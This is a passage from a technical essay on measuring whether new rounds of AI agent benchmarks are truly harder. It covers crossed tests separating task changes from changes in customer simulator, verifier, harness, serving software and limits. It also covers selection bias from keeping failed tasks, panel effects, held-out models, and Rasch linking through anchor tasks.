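τ^c-Bench, the harder benchmark that TASTE produced, makes this possible because Keren and colleagues ran the old and new tasks with two different models as the customer. The table gives Gemini-3-Flash's pass^1 scores on the airline tasks, with fifty tasks in each set.

| | GPT-5.2 as the customer | Gemini-3-Flash as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| New tasks | 0.56 | 0.34 |

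Suppose a team had used GPT-5.2 as the customer for the old tasks and switched to Gemini-3-Flash for the new ones. The score would fall from 0.82 to 0.34, a drop of 0.48. The other two scores make it possible to divide up this drop:

task part = S(new tasks, old method) − S(old tasks, old method)

method part = S(old tasks, new method) − S(old tasks, old method)

interaction = total change − task part − method part

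Here the task part is −0.26, the method part is −0.10 and the interaction is −0.12, so the two changes together lowered the score by 0.12 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Because of the interaction, the tasks' share of the drop depends on the order of the changes. If the team changes the tasks first, while GPT-5.2 is still the customer, the tasks account for 0.26 and the customer for 0.22. If it first changes the customer to Gemini-3-Flash, the tasks account for 0.38 and the customer for 0.10. Both figures for the tasks are correct for the customer used. Averaging the two orders gives 0.32 for the tasks and 0.16 for the customer, but a team should publish all four scores, because changing the tasks didn't produce a drop of 0.32 with either customer.

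A method change can also hide added difficulty. With the opposite switch, from Gemini-3-Flash as the customer on the old tasks to GPT-5.2 on the new ones, the score would fall only from 0.72 to 0.56. On the retail tasks, the same switch would raise DeepSeek-3.1's score from 0.47 to 0.54, making the new tasks look easier. When the customer was the same for both sets, its score stayed at 0.47 with Gemini-3-Flash and fell from 0.67 to 0.54 with GPT-5.2.

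The crossed test removes the effect of the method, but it can't replace the validity checks, because the task part still covers everything about the tasks, including any that are broken.

### How much fifty tasks can show

With one run per task, each of the four airline scores has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07. The average task part of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The interaction, which is the difference between 0.26 and 0.38, could be chance because it is smaller than its standard error of about 0.13.

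These figures are rough because Keren and colleagues published no error bars. The number of runs per score may also vary. All ten airline pass^1 scores with GPT-5.2 as the customer are multiples of 0.02, which is what single runs of fifty tasks would give. Several scores with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer are not multiples of 0.02, so they must average more than one run.

Five agents attempted both sets of airline tasks with both customers. The table shows how far each agent's pass^1 fell from the old tasks to the new ones.

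| Agent | Fall with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer | Fall with GPT-5.2 as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The average fall is nearly the same with either customer, although GPT-5.2's fall is three times as large when it also plays the customer. A claim about the tasks is therefore safer if it rests on several agents. Gemini-3-Flash's retail scores fall by 0.44 and 0.32 with the two customers, the same pattern as in its airline results. That makes a real interaction more likely for this agent, though its telecom falls of 0.35 and 0.33 are almost equal.

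Running the fifty old airline tasks once more to get the extra scores costs only about $4 with Gemini-3-Flash and $25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the average prices in the paper.

### Two metrics on the same runs

A change of metric is the easiest method change to test, because a team can calculate both metrics from stored runs. With Gemini-3-Flash as both agent and customer, the airline scores are:

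| | pass^1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| New tasks | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Switching from pass^1 to pass^3 lowers the score on the unchanged tasks by 0.16. A team that used pass^1 for the old tasks and pass^3 for the new ones would report a drop of 0.50, but the harder tasks account for only 0.38 of it if measured with pass^1, or 0.34 with pass^3.

The table also shows that an interaction depends on the scale. The new tasks lower pass^3 less than pass^1 in points (0.34 against 0.38), but more as a proportion of the old score (61% against 53%). Keren and colleagues report proportions, so a reader who wants to split a change into parts should use the scores themselves.

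The paper's headline result may mix pass^1 and pass^3 scores. According to the abstract, Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. But the agent's lowest pass^1 score on the new tasks is 0.34. In the main results, 0.28 appears only as its pass^3 score on airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the customer, where its pass^1 score is 0.56.

The paper also leaves the airline score of 0.72 out of the old range, which it mentions in the main text but not in the abstract. With all six pass^1 scores included in each range, the fall is from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61. Excluding the setup that scored 0.72 from both ranges gives a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.44–0.61. The 0.28 may be a slip, and the new tasks clearly lower this agent's scores either way, but the headline figures overstate the drop.

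### CUA-SEE's change of verifier

CUA-SEE, the loop that makes desktop tasks harder over four rounds, changed its tasks and its verifiers at the same time. The original tasks in round 0 used OSWorld's verifiers. From round 1 on, Wang and colleagues used new verifiers, which read the program's state and divide each task into separate checks.

| Agent | Round 0 passes (%) | Round 1 full passes (%) | Round 1 average score | Steps per run, round 0 → round 1 |
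|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89 | 41 | 64.8 | 12.5 → 23.7 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78 | 34 | 61.7 | 14.4 → 24.2 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80 | 38 | 61.2 | 14.1 → 29.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73 | 35 | 59.5 | 34.0 → 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 31 | 56.0 | 22.6 → 24.9 |

In round 0, every agent's average score equals its pass rate, so partial credit had no effect. It did affect round 1 scores, so comparing Kimi's 89 in round 0 with its 64.8 in round 1 mixes two metrics, as well as two verifiers and two sets of tasks. Kimi's full-pass rate, which is the same metric in both rounds, fell by 48 points between them. It fell by another 22 points over the three later rounds, so most of the total fall happened in the one step where the verifier changed.

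The new verifiers may well be stricter, since a full pass requires every check to succeed. The email program Thunderbird gives some reason for concern, because the five agents' average there fell from 97 to 34 between rounds 0 and 1, while their average in the slide program Impress rose from 76 to 79. Wang and colleagues say their software can't fully read Thunderbird's state, and they trace some wrong verdicts elsewhere to this kind of gap. But there are only seven Thunderbird tasks, so the new ones could also just be much harder.

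The team argues that changes in the verifiers don't explain the falling scores. It points to several pieces of evidence:

- each new verifier inherits checks from the previous one;
- a separate agent confirms that each task has a passing end state;
- people's agreement with the verdicts rose from 81% to 89%;
- agents took more steps and used more tokens, whatever the verifier decided.

This is reasonable evidence about rounds 1 to 4, but most of it doesn't cover the change from round 0 to round 1. The human review covered 400 of Kimi's runs, all from those later rounds, so it can't show whether OSWorld's verifiers would have been more lenient. The step counts do cover round 0 and suggest that the new tasks were longer for Kimi, Seed and Gemini. But Qwen took only one more step per run and GPT-5.5 about two more, while both models' full-pass rates fell by more than half.

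The paper also cites falls of 26.9 points for Qwen and 24.0 for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the difficulty carries over to agents that didn't guide the loop. Both falls are measured from round 0, and about half of each occurred when the verifier changed.

The paper doesn't report scores for the original tasks under the new kind of verifier, which would show how much of the fall comes from the verifier. If Kimi fully passed 70% of the original tasks under the new checks, the verifier would account for 19 of the 48 points and the tasks for 29. If it passed 85%, the split would be 4 and 44. Measuring this would require a new verifier for each of the 100 original tasks, and new runs unless the team saved the final states of the old ones. Until someone does this, round 1 is the better starting point for measuring how much harder CUA-SEE's tasks became.

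### Two method changes that hide each other

Changing one part of the method at a time seems a natural alternative to a crossed test, but it can miss most of an effect. ComtradeBench, the data-collection benchmark whose harness did most of the work, is a good example. Zhang and colleagues took seven models and one type of task, with five random versions of the data. They ran each model in the old and the new harness, and graded every run with both the old scorer, which checks format, and the new one, which checks the records. Llama-3.3-70B's average scores were:

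| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| New harness | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Changing only the scorer raises the score by 0.013, and changing only the harness lowers it by 0.464. Changing both lowers it by 0.987, so more than half of the drop comes from the interaction between the two changes. The submitted records were always correct under the old harness, so there were no errors for a better scorer to detect. Llama submitted no correct records under the new harness, but the old scorer still gave it credit for their format.

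Grading each run with both scorers needs no extra model calls, and it can overturn a finding about difficulty. In another experiment, the team predicted that agents would do worse when faults became more frequent during a task than when the same average number of faults was spread evenly. On the old scorer, which the team had specified in advance, GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower when faults escalated, a statistically significant difference. When the team graded the same runs on whether the records were correct, the difference was close to zero. The escalating faults had affected parts of the old score unrelated to whether the records were correct.

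### Simulated and real customers

Simulators differ from people as well as from one another. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent's pass rate was up to 14 points higher with a simulator than with people. Switching to a simulator that behaved exactly like the participants could therefore lower scores on unchanged tasks.

A single correction of 14 points wouldn't work for every task, because the gap between simulators and people varies with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the size of the gap across the levels. The average gap was 0.096 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.172 with GPT-5.1. Separate groups of people playing the customer differed from one another by 0.081 on the same measure, so GPT-4o's gap is only slightly larger than the variation between groups of people.

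A lower agent score doesn't show that a simulator is more realistic, either. The study included four models that other teams had trained to imitate users or human behaviour. The agent did worse with all four than with people, probably because these models were bad at following the task instructions.

The choice between a database check and customers' opinions matters even more. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's verifier had marked as failures. The verifier may still be right, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record. Scores would not be comparable if one round used the database check and the next used customer ratings.

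Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. For a new round, that set should include old and new tasks. If the new tasks lower scores about as much with people as with the simulator, the simulator probably isn't causing the fall.

### Changing the harness

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on the same 274 workplace tasks. For nine of the models, the average scores in the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. The team measures how well a particular model and harness fit together with:

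interaction = score of the pair − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Qwen3.8-27B averages 52.8 across the harnesses, a harness called Goose averages 62.5 across the models, and the overall average is 65.0. If the model and harness effects were additive, Qwen would score 50.3 in Goose. It scored 25.9, so the interaction is about −24 points. One cause is that Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. In the 261 runs that the team inspected for each harness, Qwen made 68 such calls in Goose. In OpenCode, which has the tool, it made no calls to missing tools. A new round with more files to read could therefore look especially hard for Qwen in Goose.

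The effect of the harness also depends on the tasks. On 71 tasks that involve some form of recovery, Gemma-4-31B scored 16.0 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose, but on the other tasks the difference was 3.3 points. If a new round contained more recovery tasks, Gemma's score would fall further in Goose than in OpenCode.

The measured effect of changing the harness can also depend on the metric. GLM-5.3's average score was similar in OpenCode (70.3) and Codex (68.6), but it met every requirement on 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and only 22.3% in Codex. A team that tested a new harness using only average scores could miss a large change in the share of tasks that meet every requirement.

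A correction for a change of harness that suits one model may not suit another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual office work, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass@1 of 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. GLM-5.1's scores in four harnesses differed by less than 0.01. Applying Claude's correction to GLM-5.1 would wrongly lower its score by about 22 points.

Some score gaps between harnesses are partly noise. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and task only once. The 0.267 shift among τ-bench's harnesses came from 15 tasks per combination, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the noise in single attempts is about as large. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for not checking whether a new harness changes the score more than repeating the run does. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the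 benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a careless setup can make a harness look bad. *MedicalHarness* (2026) treats variation between repeated runs as a separate part of the score, alongside the model, the harness and their interaction. A crossed test can do the same if the team repeats at least one of its four combinations.

### Serving software

Open-weight models need serving software, which runs the model and translates between it and the harness. It turns the harness's list of tools into text for the model, then turns the model's reply back into a tool call. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool request to small models through four such programs:

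- Ollama refused the request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model had run;
- llama.cpp accepted it, using the same model files;
- vLLM's default settings refused it for both models tested;
- SGLang accepted it, but by default returned the model's reply as plain text instead of a tool call.

The harness in this study stored a refusal as an ordinary message from the model, so counting valid tool calls would give the model a score of 0% even though it had never seen the task.

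The format matters even when the software accepts a request. The next table gives the percentage of a model's replies that contained a valid tool call, averaged over eight versions of a coding task in Ollama.

| Model | Tools listed in the request | Tools listed in the request and explained in the prompt | Tools explained only in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 23 | 82 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60 | 80 | 92 |
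| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 82 | 44 |
| Phi-3-mini | Refused | Not run | 38 |

Moving the tool list from the request to the prompt would raise both Qwen models' rates and lower Llama's. The exact figures are uncertain, and the 95% interval for Phi-3 runs from 12% to 75%. The rates also depend on the averaging method. With prompt instructions, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B's rate was 34% when each attempt counted equally and 85% when each reply did, because one attempt had 41 replies that mostly repeated valid calls.

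These results concern small models and valid calls, so they don't show how much serving software changes the task scores of leading agents. But if a team moves an open-weight model to a different server between rounds, it should be suspicious of a sudden score near zero. Tang and Zheng advise checking first for refused or empty requests, then for a missing setting that recognises tool calls. The team should rule out both before blaming the model or the new tasks.

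### Limits that tighten as tasks grow

Even an unchanged limit on steps or time can lower scores when tasks get longer, because the agent is more likely to reach it. Suppose a variant of Ana's task asks the agent to change several reservations, and a team tests it with two limits. The pass rates in this example are hypothetical.

| | 30 actions allowed | 60 actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 90% | 90% |
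| Longer variant | 55% | 80% |

The variant seems to lower the pass rate by 35 points with the short limit, but lowers it by 10 with the longer limit. Testing both limits on the original task alone would show no effect, so the team has to test them on the new tasks too.

The same limit can also affect one harness far more than another. In the Harness-Bench runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot averaged 38 requests to the model per task, while the other six harnesses averaged between 9 and 15. Nanobot used more than 40 requests on 85 of the 274 tasks, and 51 of those attempts still scored at least 0.80. Yao and colleagues allowed 150 turns, but a limit of 40 requests could have cut the share of Nanobot's attempts scoring at least 0.80 from 54% to about 36%, without affecting this model in any other harness.

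Published timeout rates help show how much a time limit could lower a score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists a submission to Terminal-Bench 2.0 that scored 76.4%, with 7.9% of its attempts running out of time. If all of those attempts failed but would have passed with more time, the score would have been 84.3%, so the time limit lowered it by at most 7.9 points.

Leaving out runs that reach the step limit can hide real failures. In its separate search for one agent's limits, CUA-SEE excludes runs that score zero after using all 50 steps. This avoids treating them as clear failures, but it also removes attempts at long tasks that the agent may have been unable to finish with any number of steps. Counting these runs once as failures and once as passes gives a range that must contain the true score. If the range is too wide to be useful, the team needs to repeat some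 runs with a higher step limit.

A limit on an agent's output can make a perfect score impossible. One ComtradeBench task required the agent to write out 750 rows in a single submission, which was more than the limit allowed, so even a perfect agent could score no more than 0.46. Zhang and colleagues left the task out of their results.

The same team also tested a limit on data requests that tightened partway through the task, and all three models did worse. But a simple script that retried after every fault lost 0.096, more than any model did, so the limit itself could account for the drop. Running a script like this on the old and new tasks is an easy way to check whether the limit has become the main obstacle.

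### When a full crossing is impossible

Some new tasks need a verifier that can't be applied to the old ones. If a new task only adds bags to Ana's booking, τ-bench's verifier still works, because it can compare the final database with the one the new reference solution produces. But if Ana also asks for a calendar file with her new flight times, the database comparison can't check that file, and the old tasks have no calendar file for a new verifier to check.

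In that case, the team can keep the old check as a separate score. On the new task, it would report how often the agent gets the booking right and how often it gets both the booking and the file right. The booking score is comparable across rounds because the check hasn't changed. CUA-SEE's records show which checks each verifier kept from the previous version, so a team could similarly score agents on those checks alone, though they may cover only the easier parts of a task.

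If the old and new verifiers have no checks in common, people can grade a sample of attempts from both rounds. The reviewers should use the same standard for both and not see the verifier's verdicts. Their judgements give two error rates for each verifier, the share of wrong attempts it passes (a) and the share of correct attempts it fails (b). The team can then estimate the true pass rate:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

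Suppose agents pass 80% of the old tasks, and the old verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 2% of correct ones. Correcting for these errors gives a pass rate of 81%. On the new tasks, agents pass 55%, and the new verifier accepts 2% of wrong attempts and rejects 15% of correct ones, so the corrected rate is 64%. The correction reduces the fall from 25 points to about 17. If the verifier's error rates come from a small review, the corrected rate is still very uncertain. For example, if the 15% is based on 50 correct attempts, its standard error is 5 points, and a change of that size moves the corrected rate by about 4 points.

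Before paying for a human review, a team can run both verifiers on four prepared answers: one correct, one empty, one incomplete and one with invented data. When Zhang and colleagues did this with ComtradeBench's old scorer, correct and invented records both scored 0.987, and an empty file scored 0.648. τ-bench's verifier passed a correct conversation and rejected versions with a wrong database change or a wrong answer. This test can quickly show that two verifiers are measuring different things, but it can't estimate error rates on real attempts.

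A full crossing may also require too many runs when many parts of the method change. If the harness, verifier, simulator and time limit all change, the old and new versions can be combined into 16 methods, and testing each on both sets of tasks would take 32 sets of runs. The team can start by treating the four changes as one new method, which needs only four sets of runs. It needs to test the changes separately only if the method part or the interaction is large enough to matter.

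If the team can do only one extra set of runs, it should run the old tasks under the new method. It can then compare the old and new tasks under the method that later rounds will use. If it can't do even that, it should report the new scores as a new series, without calculating a percentage fall from the old scores.

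## Allowing for selection and chance, and putting rounds on one scale

A team can exaggerate how much harder a new round is even if it keeps the model and the evaluation method fixed. This happens most easily when it chooses the new tasks based on which ones the model failed.

### Keeping tasks that a model just failed

Suppose a generator writes a large batch of tasks, and a model's true pass rate varies across them according to a Beta(7,3) distribution. The mean is 0.70, and about 86% of the tasks have a true pass rate between 50% and 90%. The team runs the model three times on each task and keeps the tasks it fails every time. If p is a task's true pass rate, the share of tasks kept is the average of (1 − p)³:

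(3 × 4 × 5) / (10 × 11 × 12) = 0.045, or about 4.5%

The model's score on the kept tasks is 0%, because the team chose them that way. If the model attempts them again, it passes 54%. Three failures turn Beta(7,3) into Beta(7,6), which has a mean of 7/13. The kept tasks are harder than the rest of the batch, but by 16 points instead of 70. Stricter selection finds harder tasks only slowly:

| Failures in a row required | Tasks kept | Pass rate on fresh runs |
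|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 39% |

The exaggeration depends on how much the tasks' true pass rates differ. If every task had a true pass rate of exactly 70%, the model would fail 2.7% of them three times in a row, and would pass 70% of those on fresh runs. If the model nearly always passed most tasks and nearly always failed the others (a Beta(0.7,0.3) distribution, with the same mean), it would pass only about 18% of the tasks it had failed three times on fresh runs.

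A difficulty ratchet can make this mistake twice. It picks seed tasks that the panel passes easily, sometimes by good luck, and then accepts variants that the panel fails, sometimes by bad luck. Suppose the seeds' pass rates follow Beta(7,3), and the ratchet picks seeds that the panel passed in at least seven of eight attempts and accepts variants that it passes in at most four of eight. Suppose also that every variant is exactly as hard as its seed. Some variants are still accepted by luck. For these, the pass rate in the stored runs falls from 90% on the seeds to 45% on the variants, but on fresh runs it would be 69% on both.

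The remedy is to choose tasks on one set of runs and report scores from another, for both seeds and variants. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures selection bias in loops that repeatedly rewrite an instruction and keep the best-scoring version. With 16 test items for selection, the loops overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average, when the true gain was 6.2. With 256 items, they overstated them by 1.8 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias. A ratchet selects for low scores, so its bias makes scores look too low and tasks look harder than they are.

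Fresh runs can also change which tasks qualify. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) examines two systems, Agent0 and R-Zero, that select training tasks within a target range of difficulty. On fresh responses, 52% of Agent0's chosen tasks and 42% of R-Zero's fell outside that range. Dropping the variants that look too easy the second time is another round of selection, so a team that does this needs a third set of runs to score the rest.

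### Chance in the fresh runs

Fresh runs remove this bias but leave noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) studied 60,000 agent runs and found that a single-run pass^1 estimate could change by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run used. Small benchmarks are noisier. *TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) ran agents once on each of 56 video-editing tasks and got 95% intervals of about ±11 points.

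Repeating the runs helps, but only up to a point. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the sampling of tasks from the sampling of runs on each task. With n tasks and k runs per task, the variance of the average score is

V_tasks / n + V_runs / (n × k)

where V_tasks is the variance of the true pass rates and V_runs is the average of p(1 − p). For Beta(7,3), these are 0.019 and 0.191. Fifty tasks with one run each give a standard error of 6.5 points, and four runs each reduce it to 3.7. Spending the same 200 runs on 200 different tasks would reduce it to 3.2. The advantage of new tasks is larger when pass rates vary more. With Beta(0.7,0.3), the two designs give 5.1 and 3.2.

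When each variant has its own seed task, the team can average the score differences within each pair. This is usually more precise than comparing the two overall scores, because a seed and its variant share much of what makes them easy or hard.

### A change in the mix of tasks

A new round may also contain a different mix of tasks, as in EvoProbe, the loop that directs new cybersecurity tasks at the phase where agents fail. Guo and colleagues had eight models write six tasks each for the first round, and three of those models write six each for the second. All eight models attempted every task three times in both rounds. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

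| Tasks | Number of tasks | Mean pass^3 | Model–task pairs with three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all eight writers | 48 | 30.47% | 117 of 384 |
| Round 1, the five writers not used again | 30 | 42.5% | 102 of 240 |
| Round 1, the three writers used again | 18 | 10.42% | 15 of 144 |
| Round 2, the same three writers | 18 | 6.25% | 9 of 144 |

Between the full rounds, the fall is 24 points, but most of it comes from dropping the five writers whose tasks were easier. With the same three writers in both rounds, the fall is 4.2 points. Guo and colleagues rightly use this matched comparison, which also has the same number of tasks in each category. They report it as a relative fall of 40%, which makes a difference of six model–task pairs sound large.

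A difference of six pairs could easily be due to chance. If all the pairs were independent, the fall of 4.2 points would have a standard error of about 3.2, and the true standard error is probably higher because the eight models attempted the same 18 tasks. Pass^3 fell for five models, stayed the same for two and rose for GPT-5.5. The average task score, which includes partial credit, is better evidence. It fell for every model, and from 4.07 to 3.59 out of 10 overall. Even so, one unusually hard set of 18 tasks could lower all eight scores.

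The team chose the three writers whose first-round tasks had the lowest average scores, excluding each writer's attempts at its own tasks. The averages were 3.23, 3.97 and 4.20, and the next lowest was 6.37. Some of those low scores may have been luck, in which case the same writers' next tasks would tend to be a little easier without any change in method. The selection would therefore hide an increase in difficulty rather than create one, though the effect is probably small given the wide gap to the fourth writer. Asking the three writers for another 18 tasks without the diagnostic feedback would show what the feedback added.

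If two rounds have different mixes of tasks, a team can calculate a score for each group of tasks, such as each domain or writer, and weight the groups the same way in both rounds. This works only for groups that appear in both.

### Tasks that are unfair to particular models

Fresh runs correct for bad luck but not for a model's lasting weaknesses. For example, models A and B might each pass 80% of a varied set of booking tasks, but A tends to offer customers flights with no free seats, while B tends to ignore budgets. A ratchet that uses only A will collect variants with full flights. A will score below B on these variants however many fresh runs it gets, so the ranking depends on which model was in the panel.

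This problem predates agent benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed questions from four language-understanding test sets that simple classifiers built on a chosen "adversary" model could answer. They repeated this with 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries left questions that were harder for nearly all models. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

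The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. A model usually dropped several places, and never rose, on questions filtered with its own base model. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may have been ambiguity. Phang and colleagues note that the rankings may also have changed because many models scored close to chance on the filtered questions. They advise against measuring the difficulty of such a set with the model that helped build it.

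Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the penalty for taking part in a panel that selects coding tasks. A task was kept if fewer than half of the panel solved it. One member's vote changes the outcome only when the other votes leave the task at the threshold. The task is then kept if that member fails it and dropped if it passes. If the same attempts count towards the member's score, its vote can lower that score but never raise it.

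On BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks, a panel member's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and by 0.39 points when it had 96. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the drop was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Most agent benchmarks use small panels, where this penalty is largest.

About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the members on answers to a different style of prompt, none of which had been used in the vote. That third can't come from luck in the original answers, so fresh runs wouldn't remove it. More of the penalty could remain in fresh runs with the original prompt, since their answers would be more like the original ones.

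When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, the penalty also affected other models in that family, which scored 0.66 points lower than comparable models from other families. The effect is small, but it means that a newer version of a panel model isn't a fully independent check.

Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose makers removed questions that most of an eight-model panel had answered correctly. On the remaining MMLU questions, five of the panel's models as a group scored 1.68 points worse than similar models that weren't on the panel. The gap was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b, whose model family had half of the panel's votes, while Yi-6B did slightly better than expected. Many pairs of models changed order, but mostly when at least one of them scored near the guessing rate. Among models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order,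 no more than random sets of questions would produce, so the selection distorted the benchmark but apparently not the ranking of these models.

None of these studies used tasks with tools and a simulated customer, so the size of the penalty there is unknown.

### Models kept out of the process

The team can check whether the added difficulty applies beyond the panel by testing held-out models, which took no part in generating or selecting the variants. If the panel's score falls by 30 points in fresh runs and the held-out models' scores fall by 28, nearly all of the added difficulty applies beyond the panel. If the held-out models' scores fall by only 10, much of it is specific to the panel. In BenchEvolver, scores fell almost equally for the panel and for models outside it.

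EvoProbe can't provide the same evidence, because all eight models that attempted its tasks had also written some of them. EvoProbe also dropped every candidate task on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview got full marks, which may have disadvantaged a later version of that model that was among the eight.

When a team can't keep a model out of task selection, it can leave out each panel member in turn, reselect the tasks using the other members' stored results, and score the omitted member on those tasks. In TIMELINE-BENCH, where pass marks depend on human judgements of agents' videos, Gupta and colleagues similarly score each agent against marks calculated without the judgements of its own videos.

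This is a reasonable way to calculate a final score, but it stops being an independent check once the results guide further changes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 desktop tasks and asked it to find a way to predict a model's full score from 32 of the tasks. The agent tried 34 methods, each tested by leaving out one model at a time. The error in these tests fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

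A team should therefore reserve at least one model, preferably from a different developer than the panel's models, and not use its scores in any decision, including which generator to use and when to stop. If the team revises its tasks because of that model's score, it needs a new reserved model. Li recommends naming the panel's models and their families, storing the result for each task, and reporting panel models separately from the rest.

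### Anchor tasks and the Rasch model

Held-out models help with a single comparison between old and new tasks. After several rounds, though, the latest models may never have attempted the first tasks, and the earliest models may have been retired before the last tasks appeared. Anchor tasks connect the rounds because they stay unchanged and every model attempts them.

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, turns those results into a common scale. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

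chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Equivalently, θ − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, measured in logits. Suppose a model passes 80% of the anchors and 50% of the new tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the anchors and 1 to 1 on the new tasks, so the new tasks are ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39 logits harder. If a later model passes 90% of the anchors, its odds on them are 9 to 1. Its odds on the new tasks should be a quarter of that, or 2.25 to 1, which means passing about 69% of them.

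The team can then add another round. If the later model does pass 69% of these tasks but only 50% of the next set, the next set is another 0.81 logits harder, or 2.20 above the anchors. Errors add up along such a chain, so running the anchors in every round is better than linking each round only to the one before.

These calculations treat all the tasks in a set as equally hard, which can be badly misleading. Suppose the first model's 50% came from passing half of the new tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The later model would then pass 95% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half, for an average of 58% instead of 69%. A proper analysis estimates the difficulty of each task separately. *CWE-bench* (2026) did this with 250 tasks and four attempts per agent. It estimated that 66 tasks were too hard for the strongest agent to pass even half the time, with a 95% interval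 of 48 to 78.

Small sets also give very uncertain predictions. With 50 anchors, 50 new tasks and one run of each, the prediction of 69% for the later model has a rough 95% range of 38% to 89%. Running each task several times narrows this range, as does estimating the shift in difficulty from several models.

In a larger study, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to put four robot benchmarks on one scale, linking them through the control programs that had attempted more than one. To test the scale, they hid a program's results on one benchmark and predicted its average score there from its results on the others. The predictions were off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 when the other programs' average was used as the prediction.

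An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) replaced θ with the sum of a model's ability and a harness's ability, so that they could link four coding benchmarks that had few exact combinations of model and harness in common. This predicted results well for new combinations if the model and the harness each already appeared in the data. But it assumes that a harness helps every model equally, and Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models for particular harnesses. The Harness-Bench results already contain exceptions, such as Qwen3.8-27B in Goose. Using one harness for both the anchors and the new tasks avoids the assumption.

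Ge and colleagues also tried to predict difficulty from a task's text, tests and reference solution, without running any agents on the new benchmark. They measured how often a successful attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one, where guessing gives 50%. The figures were 67–70% and 72–74% on two benchmarks left out of the training data, compared with 91% on both for an analysis that used the real results. A team can use these predictions to decide which drafts to try first, but it still needs to run agents on the anchors.

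### When anchors mislead

Saturated anchors carry little information about strong models. If a model passes 49 of 50 anchors and half of the new tasks, the new tasks seem 3.89 logits harder. Passing one fewer anchor lowers that estimate by 0.71 logits, to 3.18, and a model that passes all 50 has no finite ability estimate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a selected set of tasks loses its value as agents improve, especially after a sudden jump in ability. A team should therefore start with anchors of varied difficulty and add harder ones while some current models can still attempt both sets. It should also choose anchors before the ratchet starts, since old tasks that stayed in the benchmark because models failed them have the selection problem described earlier.

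Leaked anchors make new tasks look harder than they are. Suppose a later model is no more able than the first, but its training data contained the solutions to half of the anchors. It passes all of those and 80% of the rest, or 90% overall. It still passes 50% of the new tasks, which now seem 2.20 logits harder than the anchors instead of 1.39. Keeping some anchors private helps, because a model that does much better on the public ones may have seen them. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) suggests that a task may also have leaked if agents find it much easier than its content would predict.

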